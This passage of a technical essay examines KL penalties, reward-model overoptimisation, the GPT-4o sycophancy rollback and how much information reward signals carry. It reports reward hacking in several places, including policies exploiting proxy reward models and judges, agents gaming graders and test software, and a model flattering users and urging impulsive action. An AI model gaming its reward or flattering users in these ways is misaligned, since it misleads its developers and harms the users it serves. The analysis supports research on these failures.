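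Training can also produce a policy more extreme than the optimum. Dymetman built an example small enough to calculate exactly. His sequences have three tokens, each with three possible values, and a sequence passes if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences pass, and the base model produces a passing one about 35% of the time. He trained a policy that chose each token based only on the previous one, so it couldn't represent the filtered model. At $\beta = 0.2$, 97% of its probability went to the three sequences that repeat a single token. At $\beta = 0.1$, 97% went to one of them. The filtered model would have given about half of its probability to the six passing sequences that don't repeat a single token, which the trained policy rarely produced.

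The policy collapsed because a slightly higher pass rate outweighs any loss of variety when $\beta$ is small, and repeating one memorised answer is an easy way for a limited model to pass every time. When Dymetman used a policy that could represent the filtered model, training still collapsed at small $\beta$. He presents the extension to real language models as a qualitative prediction, and a three-token toy model can't show how strong the effect is in a large language model.

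Experiments with RLHF also suggest that the outcome depends on the path training takes as well as on the objective's optimum. Some developers, including DeepSeek, periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. If every stage reached its optimum with an unchanged reward, two stages would multiply the original probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ twice, which is the same as halving $\beta$. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training contained 26 such stages, so under these assumptions its already small $\beta$ was equivalent to one 26 times smaller. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared these resets with a schedule that kept the original reference model and divided $\beta$ by two, then three, and so on. The two methods have the same theoretical target at each stage, but the resets worked better, probably because the penalty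 kept the policy near good responses it had already found.

### How developers use the penalty

The first RLHF paper on language models adjusted $\beta$ during training to keep the KL divergence near a chosen target. As Lambert explains, a controller raised $\beta$ when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below, changing it by at most 2% per update. This directly limits how far the policy moves in total. Developers later switched to a small fixed $\beta$, which penalises divergence but sets no limit on it.

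Work on RLVR suggests why many developers have dropped the penalty entirely. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two examples from 2025. Hu and colleagues successfully trained reasoning models without a KL term, and Yu and colleagues removed it, arguing that a model may need to move far from its starting point to reason better. Lambert and colleagues tested a small penalty for *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set $\beta$ to zero. *Terminal-RSI* (2026), another project on terminal agents, derives the formula for $\pi^*$ but notes that it does not describe the project's own training, which had no KL penalty.

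Other recent recipes keep the penalty. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), in which a model trains on the problem it is trying to solve, uses a coefficient of 0.1 for most applications and 0.01 for algorithm engineering. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), raising the coefficient to 0.04 in mathematics training delayed collapse but considerably reduced accuracy. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers an explanation for such mixed results: staying close to the base model preserves useful variety if that model is capable, but prevents the trained model from learning if it is weak.

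Without the penalty, a pass/fail reward no longer has a single best policy, because every policy that always passes gets the same score, whether it gives one correct answer or a thousand. Where training ends up then depends on the algorithm. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) shows that, in a simplified model of one common algorithm, the correct answer that starts out most likely eventually ends up with all the probability, although the reward never favoured it.

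Some restraint remains even at $\beta = 0$. The usual algorithms limit how far the policy can move in one update, though not how far it can move over thousands of them, and developers can stop training early. Lambert also cites evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model, because the policy learns from its own samples. Even in RLHF, the explicit penalty may matter less than the formula suggests. Hubinger and colleagues cite work by Gao and colleagues in which the penalty brought no extra true quality at a given distance from the starting model. The optimists' second premise is therefore a reasonable description of RLHF with a substantial penalty, but a poor one of RLVR recipes that have none. Most current assistants go through both kinds of training, so the premise can't describe the whole process.

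### When a small divergence is no protection

The penalty does not correct the reward model's mistakes. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* calls it a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a bad reward by limiting how far the policy can move. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this hedge can fail.

The paper splits the reward into true quality plus an error. Its result depends on how often very large errors occur. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding a value $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows, and light-tailed otherwise. The paper proves that with a heavy-tailed reward, there is always a policy whose average reward is as high as we like and whose KL divergence from the reference model is as close to zero as we like. If the errors are heavy-tailed, such a policy may be no better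 than the reference model in true quality.

Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so errors above 1,000 have a chance of one in a billion. A policy that raises this chance to 1% gains about 10 points of average reward or more, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference model. A policy that instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses gains as much, with a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. The same gain requires less divergence as the errors become larger and rarer. Nearly every response is then what the reference model would have written, and the gain in average reward comes from a tiny number of vastly overrated responses.

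If the errors are instead light-tailed, with probability $e^{-t}$ of exceeding $t$, both versions require about 10 nats. Larger errors become rare so quickly that looking for them doesn't reduce that number. In the heavy-tailed case, the total $Z$ in the formula for $\pi^*$ is infinite, so the objective has no best policy at any value of $\beta$.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, though Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling would overrate. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by more than 13 nats and the average reward by only about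 0.02. This is decent evidence against the catastrophe in those two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, and newer reward models may behave differently.

Even where such policies exist, training may not find them. The authors think reward and divergence would more likely both grow during training. A bounded reward, such as a pass/fail reward, rules out the problem. But bounding the reward can cause other problems when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

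Light tails alone don't make optimisation safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality keeps rising as $\beta$ falls if quality and error are light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit. Reward models probably violate the independence condition. For example, a reward model might score very good and very bad responses accurately but make large mistakes on mediocre ones. The highest scores would then go mostly to mediocre responses with lucky errors, and selecting harder for score would bring the average quality back to mediocre, even without a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues think this sort of dependence is the most likely reason why experiments have found quality falling under heavy optimisation even though the reward models they tested looked light-tailed. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

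## What happens when a reward model is optimised too hard

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something. People now usually quote a shorter version, Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In RLHF, the measure is the reward model's score, so if the law holds, a high score becomes a less reliable sign of a good response as training goes on.

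Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns high scores from the reward model even on new prompts, but those scores no longer track what users want.

To measure the effect, researchers need to know the true quality of a policy's answers at many points in training. Asking people to judge the answers each time would be very expensive.

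### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human labelling by using a model in place of people. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its score as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They call these models proxies because each one imitates the gold model imperfectly, just as an ordinary reward model imitates people.

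The researchers optimised a policy against each proxy, either with best-of-$n$ sampling, for $n$ up to 60,000, or with reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. They used the gold model only to measure the result. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With $n = 10$, best-of-$n$ chose "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with a small proxy and 0.48 with the gold model. With $n = 100$, it chose a sentence about tornadoes and sharp debris, which scored 0.90 with the proxy and −0.34 with the gold model. With $n = 30{,}000$, it chose an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The rise and fall in gold score is clear only on average over many prompts, and the gold model also makes mistakes.

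### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues measured distance as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's gold score to zero. Two simple formulas fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $a$ is how fast quality improves at first and $b$ is how fast the improvement runs out.

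Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$, this gives $a - 2bd = 0$, so the peak is at $d = a/2b$ and its height is $a^2/4b$. (A caption in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, $a - b\log d - b = 0$, so the peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and its height is $b$ times that distance.

Take some invented coefficients. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$ for best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, with a score of 1.25. A developer would reach that point by choosing the best of about 1,400 samples. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$ for reinforcement learning, the course of training looks like this:

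| KL from the starting policy (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.8 (the peak) |
| 80 | 1.1 |
| 148 | 0 |
| 200 | −0.8 |

At 148 nats the policy is no better than before training, and beyond that it is worse. The peak is fairly flat, so a developer who stops at 5 nats still gets most of the benefit. But the peak's position is very sensitive to $b$. Lowering $b$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises it from 1.8 to 3.1.

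Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

### Why the score falls

Kwa and colleagues proved that independent, light-tailed noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Responses that score 2 points above average are then, on average, 1 point above average in quality, and those that score 4 points above are 2 points above in quality. Selecting harder therefore still improves the answers, though quality rises only half as much as the score.

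Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the policy moves away from the kind of text the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may reward length without limit, and the policy will keep adding words after they stop helping. The researchers saw such very long answers in other experiments. Heavy-tailed errors, where a few responses get enormous undeserved scores, could also cause a fall, though Kwa and colleagues found little sign of them in the reward models they tested.

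Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to deliberately manipulate the reward model, so they did not expect their experiment to capture this behaviour. They warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher peaks. In the reinforcement learning runs, $a$ stayed about the same for every size and $b$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. More data helped too, but a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of distinct comparisons helped considerably, but repeating the same ones four times made no difference.

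A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The gap between its proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. This is mild evidence against the idea that a more capable model exploits a reward model more severely, but it rests on only two sizes, both small by current standards.

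The KL penalty result matters most for the optimists' argument. When Gao and colleagues added a penalty, the policy settled closer to its starting point. At any given distance, its proxy score was higher than without the penalty, as we would expect from an objective that favours the most reward per nat, but its gold score, which measured quality, was the same. The penalty therefore had the same effect on quality as stopping early.

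So the penalty keeps training safe only if the developer makes it strong enough to stop the policy before the peak. The developer can't locate the peak from the proxy's score, because the score keeps rising past it. The summarisation experiment that Simplicia relies on fits this account. It shows that a short distance was safe in that case, and the penalty is one way to keep the distance short.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings, and their algorithm also limited the size of each update. Lambert's textbook claims instead that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimisation at a given distance, though training may take more steps to get there. In his lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, he calls the penalty the main tool developers use in practice. This could be true even if Gao and colleagues are right, because controlling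 how far a policy moves is useful.

Other methods try to keep the reward accurate rather than keep the policy close to its starting point. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes steering training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change to an answer changes its score a lot. These peaks are often errors, such as when a language model acting as judge gives a wrong answer a high score because of its formatting. In one run on school mathematics, the policy learned to exploit a judge that had been given the correct answers, and true performance collapsed. Penalising sharpness prevented the collapse, and it worked better than a KL penalty across several tasks. The method may not help when a reward model is wrong over a broad, smooth region, for example if it rewards flattery in general.

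Developers can also retrain the reward model on the policy's new responses. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts a large benefit. With the invented coefficients, one run to 80 nats ends with a gold score of 1.1. If the developer stops at 20 nats, retrains the reward model and covers the same distance $d$ again, the gold score is 3.6, twice the 1.8 it reached after the first 20 nats. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this procedure with a gold model. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared.

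### Distance is a poor measure of danger

Reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence from the initial model than best-of-$n$ does for a similar effect, about ten times as much in Lambert's reading of the results. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without raising the score. A well-targeted change can also alter its behaviour greatly while adding little divergence.

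*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a possible case of the small shift, in a model trained on legal questions with reinforcement learning and an imperfect reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%, while the recorded KL divergence stayed below 0.01. (If this is an average per token, as such records often are, the divergence over a 300-token answer would be about 2 nats.) The test set was small, but the fall continued. After training, accuracy on a set of 320 questions was 43 percentage points lower than before, and the answers were 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

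### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, can still be over-optimised, using summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters at seven strengths of the KL constraint, and measured how often GPT-4 preferred each model's summary to the one in the dataset.

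With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the constraint loosened and the models moved further. With loose constraints, models often did best after seeing a quarter of the training data and got worse as they saw the rest. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall.

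Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall to the fact that the comparisons don't fully determine how a policy should distribute probability. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses and two contradictory comparisons, one preferring the first response to the second and the other the reverse. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between those two responses' probabilities, and it is lowest when they are equally likely (assuming the reference model treats them alike). A policy can achieve this by giving each of them half the probability, or by giving almost all the probability to the third response, which nobody judged, and splitting the rest equally between the first two. Real comparisons cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so training can raise the probability of many outputs that no one has rated. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods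 moved substantial probability to responses outside the data.

Model size mattered more here than in the earlier experiment. The model with 1 billion parameters overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest one overoptimised less, especially with IPO. Size probably mattered more because a DPO policy is also its own reward model, so a larger policy is also a better reward model. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length changed the curve, but performance still fell.

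The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern across RLHF, DPO and methods that only select among samples, so overoptimisation is not unique to reinforcement learning. It seems to occur with any method that optimises hard enough against a limited set of comparisons.

### How much optimisation the data can support

If the comparisons are the limit, a developer needs to know how far a policy can be optimised with a given number of them. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data without finding a clean rule, but *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one.

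Their theory treats optimisation as picking the best of many random draws. If the quality of responses follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand is about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million only about 4.9. A policy that moves $K$ nats can select roughly as hard as someone picking from $e^K$ responses. But $M$ comparisons contain information about at most $2M$ responses, so picking from a larger pool gains nothing. Aouad and colleagues prove that the improvement in true quality can't exceed

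$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that could answer a given prompt. Their advice is to let the policy move about $\log(pM)$ nats. If we invent a value of 1% for $p$, then 300,000 comparisons support about 8 nats, and doubling the data adds only 0.7.

To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found the highest gold score that optimisation against it could reach. This peak grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noise-free labels. When they added realistic noise, which changed a third of the labels, it explained about 95% to 96%. The data clearly ruled out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. For the smallest proxy,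 they could not distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$.

The study selected or reweighted responses from pools of 8,192 per prompt instead of training policies. This limits the best-of-$n$ distance to about 8 nats, and reinforcement learning can go much further. The number of prompts grew with the number of comparisons, so part of the benefit may come from a wider range of prompts. As in the earlier work, a model supplied the preferences. If the rule holds for people's preferences, even a vast number of comparisons supports only a modest amount of useful optimisation, which strongly limits what preference training can achieve.

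### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The laboratory experiments have a gold score that shows when optimisation has gone too far. OpenAI had no equivalent when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's own account, explains how the company came to release a sycophantic model.

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably increased the sycophancy further.

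The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it because users had responded well. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said it will test for sycophancy and treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a launch.

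This episode doesn't fit Gao and colleagues' curve neatly, though people often cite it as a case of overoptimisation. OpenAI published no measurements of how far the model had moved. The update also changed the mixture of rewards, so the cause may have been a worse reward rather than stronger optimisation of the same one. Lambert's intuition is that reinforcement learning always improves whichever reward is easiest to improve, which would explain why a new signal could outweigh the older ones. Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to test that explanation.

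The episode does show a gap that the gold-model experiments don't measure. Gao and colleagues measured the difference between a proxy and the labels it learned from, and they acknowledge that the labels also differ from what people really want. In April 2025, real users preferred the worse model, at least at first. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Stopping early works only if some measurement gets worse when the model does, and the user ratings apparently didn't get worse.

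Something similar happened with Meta's Llama 4 in the same month. Lambert recounts that Meta submitted an experimental version to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. That version gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji, and it came second. The version Meta released behaved quite differently and later ranked far lower.

Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* uses a definition of sycophancy in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. OpenAI's explanation doesn't require any such pursuit.

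### Worse answers, not superhuman ones

These results fit the shaping view in one important way. When researchers pushed policies well past the peak, they got rambling answers and confident nonsense. The policies became better at earning a particular score, but the experiments show no sign that they became better at anything else. A developer who optimises too hard will usually get a poor chatbot that users complain about, rather than a system that pursues human approval with superhuman skill. The developer can then restore the old version, as OpenAI did.

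But the curves fall only because the judge could detect the faults. An answer whose faults both the proxy and the gold model missed would count as an improvement, as the pothole answer did. Doomimir worried about this kind of failure, and these experiments can't rule it out. The policies were also too weak to manipulate anyone deliberately. Lambert sees the same problem today in agents that exploit graders and testing software instead of doing the task, and more capable models have more ways to cheat.

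The results also contradict any claim that RLHF is mild by nature. Without a strong enough penalty, training continues past the peak. Most assistants are mild partly because developers limit how far the model moves from its starting point or end the run early, as DeepSeek did when it used its learned rewards only for the last 400 steps. "RLHF only shapes behaviour" is therefore a fair description of RLHF as careful developers practise it, but optimising the same objective without these limits would change the outputs much more.

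It is hard to know when to stop optimising against a reward model. Lambert describes a method from Anthropic that splits the preference data in half and trains a separate reward model on each half. Developers train the policy against one and track its score on the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. This method catches errors peculiar to one reward model, but it would probably miss a preference for flattery, because the people who supplied the two halves of the data would share it.

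## How much a reward signal can change a model

The optimists' third premise, that the reward signal is too small to build a new mind, is based on how much information training supplies. Information is usually measured in bits, and one bit is what we learn from a fair coin toss. An event with probability $p$ supplies $-\log_2 p$ bits when it happens, so we learn more from less likely events.

### At most one bit per attempt

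Pretraining supplies some information with every token. With about 100,000 possible tokens, as in GPT-4, a model that knew nothing about text would get roughly 16 bits from each one. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a model gets about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining, because it soon learns to predict most tokens fairly well.

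With a pass-or-fail reward, the model writes a whole attempt before it learns the result. If it passes with probability $p$, an attempt supplies on average

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The maximum is 1 bit, when the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 10% the average is 0.47 bits, at 1% it is 0.08, and at 0.1% it is 0.01. Very easy tasks are just as uninformative, so a pass rate of 99% also gives 0.08.

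If a model writes 10,000 tokens to solve a mathematics problem and gets it right half the time, the reward for each attempt supplies one bit of information. Pretraining on 10,000 tokens of text would supply about 30,000 bits. Ord thinks attempts were typically at least this long when developers trained early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. For software and research tasks that take a person more than an hour, he guesses that each attempt takes a million tokens, so the reward supplies less than one bit per million tokens generated, compared with about 3 million bits from pretraining on a million tokens.

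DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts over its whole training run. If each earned only a pass or a fail, the rewards supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. Ord estimates that GPT-4 was pretrained on about 10 trillion tokens. At 3 bits each, that is nearly six million times as much information.

Ord warns that these figures are upper limits on what a model can learn from the signal. Partial credit would raise the limit for reinforcement learning, though he doubts that a model could get more than a few useful bits from it. He also notes that much of the information in pretraining data is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. His best guess is that reinforcement learning makes models very good at the tasks developers choose but produces fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with each larger round of pretraining.

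The one-bit limit applies to a single pass-or-fail reward, not to reinforcement learning in general. AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, started with no human games. At every move, its network learned to match the choices of a search that looked further ahead, which supplied far more than one bit per game. A reward signal that carries enough information can therefore teach a model a great deal from scratch, but the third premise is about the sparse rewards that developers mostly use for language models.

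### What a human comparison supplies

Preference training is limited instead by the number of comparisons people can make. If a contractor compares two lists of career ideas, each 300 tokens long, the choice supplies at most one bit for 600 tokens. That is still a far better rate than one bit per million tokens.

Human judgements are also noisy. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If each pair of responses has a right answer, and contractors choose it independently and with the same probability, then each contractor is right about 84% of the time. Each comparison then gives only about 0.36 bits of information about the right answer.

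InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so a ranking of four supplies at most 4.6 bits. A ranking of nine supplies at most 18.5 bits, even though it contains 36 pairwise comparisons, because many of those follow from the others. Over 33,000 prompts, the total is between 150,000 and 610,000 bits before allowing for noise. Pretraining supplies 610,000 bits in about 200,000 tokens, roughly the length of one long novel. Yet this feedback, together with supervised fine-tuning, was enough for a small InstructGPT model to beat the original GPT-3.

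The reward model complicates the count, because it can score as many responses as the developer likes. But its information about what people want comes only from the contractors' choices and its own pretraining, so scoring more responses doesn't add any. Once the policy has learned what the scores convey about people's preferences, further training mostly teaches it the reward model's mistakes.

### The case for imitation

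Steven Byrnes argued in July 2026 that language models still get most of their abilities from imitation, by which he means pretraining and SFT. He didn't know what share of training compute goes to RLVR. One source had guessed 20%, and he thought it might be over half. He estimated that even at half, RLVR might supply only 0.01% of the information. If every token takes the same compute and pretraining supplies 3 bits per token, that estimate implies one bit for every 3,300 tokens generated in RLVR, a higher rate than Ord's figures give.

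Byrnes also compares the two kinds of training by how much each raises the chance of success. In his made-up example, a network with random weights would complete a task about once in $10^{100}$ attempts. Imitation raises the chance to 0.1%, and RLVR raises it from there to 90%. Imitation therefore multiplies the chance by $10^{97}$, or 322 bits, and RLVR multiplies it by 900, or about 10 bits. Byrnes accepts that those 10 bits matter a great deal in practice, since few people would use a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

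Byrnes offers other evidence that RLVR hasn't remade the model. The reward in RLVR usually depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't keep the model's written reasoning readable. If RLVR had remade the model, we might expect that reasoning to drift into strings of tokens that mean nothing to people. The reasoning of leading models can be odd, but people can still mostly follow it. AI companies still buy text for models to imitate, especially experts' written reasoning, although Byrnes couldn't separate this spending from what they pay for reinforcement learning tasks. He also cites studies in which base models, given enough attempts, solved many of the same problems as RLVR models.

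Several commenters doubted that readable reasoning shows much about how far RLVR has changed a model. They argued that human language may be an efficient way to work through a problem, and that a language model has to write down most of what it will use later. A mathematician can have a new idea and still record it in ordinary words. Byrnes replied that a model could pick up some new ideas while its reasoning stayed readable, but that RLVR could not then have transformed it completely. He compared a complete transformation to a teenager becoming a specialist in number theory decades after her first course. Her later notes would make no sense to her younger self, even the parts in plain English.

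Another commenter asked why companies would use so much compute on such an inefficient method. Byrnes answered that RLVR makes a small change that companies particularly want, and that no method using less compute can produce it first. Once one model can reason well, another can learn to imitate it with much less compute, but somebody has to train the first one. His answer is plausible, and it shows why a training method's share of the information is a poor guide to its importance.

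### Why a few bits can go a long way

A commenter objected that a new goal may take very little information, the same objection that weakened the third premise. Most of what pretraining teaches, such as which pastry a bakery is known for, is irrelevant to whether a model is safe. General methods are compact by comparison, and the commenter noted that a complete reinforcement learning program fits in about 500 lines of Python.

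A simple calculation supports the objection. Picking one goal from a million that a model can already represent takes only 20 bits, because $2^{20}$ is about a million. An ideal learner could get that from a few dozen well-chosen comparisons, even noisy ones. Gradient descent would probably need many more, but InstructGPT's contractors supplied over 100,000 bits. The reward signal therefore contains easily enough information to select a goal, though far too little to teach a model English.

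Byrnes accepted most of this, but thought that pretraining also shapes goals. A base model may continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and if the model has tools, that plan becomes an action. He expected reinforcement learning to make models more ruthless as developers used more of it, but could not calculate from first principles how quickly it would displace what models had learned by imitation.

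Two days after Byrnes's essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge published an explanation of how so little information can produce such large gains. He was puzzled that RLVR often improves a model noticeably within ten steps. Ten steps of the size used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero contain 5,120 attempts and provide at most 5,120 bits of information, about as much as 100 words of plain text.

Millidge answers that the bits in RLVR are all about the task. Pretraining supplies far more bits, but they are about predicting every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether the model solves a given problem. When a model learns to predict a solution word by word, the few choices that made it work are easily lost among all the others. In RLVR, a pass or a fail depends only on whether the whole attempt worked. This also explains why RLVR improves the model on the tasks it rewards and does little for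 the rest.

To support this, Millidge says that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation provides a signal on every token. He gives no measurements and calls his account speculative. Unlike imitating successes, reinforcement learning also makes failed attempts less likely, so the difference may have more than one cause.

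The same account explains why RLVR needs a strong base model. GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, compares each attempt with the others on the same question. If every attempt fails, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. With 16 attempts per question, a model that passes 10% of the time succeeds at least once on about 81% of questions, while one that passes 0.1% of the time does so on fewer than 2%. Developers often train the model first on text that resembles the behaviour they want, so that some attempts succeed when reinforcement learning begins.

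### How many weights change

Byrnes first suggested that if RLVR supplies 0.01% of the information, it probably also makes about 0.01% of the changes to the weights, unless the learning rates are very different. A commenter pointed out that this doesn't follow, because one bit of reward can change a very large number of weights. After a successful attempt, training raises the probability of every token in it, much as pretraining would if the attempt were a web page.

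Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after training and counted the weights that stayed the same to within 0.00001. After reinforcement learning or preference training, 69% to 96% of the weights were unchanged in most of the models they examined. After SFT on text from other sources, only 6% to 15% were unchanged.

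| Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|
| DPO, Tulu 3 with 8 billion parameters | 81% |
| DPO, Tulu 3 with 70 billion parameters | 95% |
| PPO (an algorithm common in RLHF), a Mistral mathematics model | 81% |
| GRPO, DeepSeekMath with 7 billion parameters | 69% |
| GRPO, DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86% |
| SFT on text from other sources | 6–15% |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | 91% |
| DPO on responses unlike the model's own | about 7% |

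The last two rows suggest that the training text matters more than the method. Few weights change when a model learns from responses close to what it would have written anyway, even under SFT, while nearly all of them change when the responses are unfamiliar, even under DPO. The KL penalty made almost no difference in a test with GRPO, where 70% of the weights stayed the same with the penalty and 69% without it.

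*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) claims that, of the many policies that could solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find one whose outputs stay close to the starting model's. If so, the optimists' second premise may be partly right, for a reason they didn't give.

But counting unchanged weights understates how much training changes the model. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that training computes a nonzero update for about 99% of the weights at every step. Most of these updates don't show up because models usually run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, which registers a change only if it exceeds about 1/256 of the weight's size. A weight of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004, but a typical reinforcement learning step moves it by about 0.000003, so it would take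 around 13 steps in the same direction for the change to show up.

Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that about 99% of the weights looked the same from one step to the next in BF16, a 16-bit number format. A weight that looks unchanged has often moved by too little for BF16 to record. The training software keeps a more precise copy of each weight, where these small changes add up. Miahi and Belilovsky also cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that the weights no longer appear unchanged when the whole of training uses 32-bit numbers.

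Rounding is only part of the explanation. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that low precision makes an existing pattern easier to see. It found that reinforcement learning tends to change fewer of the weights that contribute most to a layer's strongest directions than chance would predict. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The new models scored at least as well as the originals, and their weights matched to within 0.0001.

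Mukherjee and colleagues found the weight changes spread fairly evenly through the layers, whereas *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found most of them in the middle layers. Both found that more weights change as training goes on. In the run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed, the share of weights left unchanged appeared to level off at around 80%.

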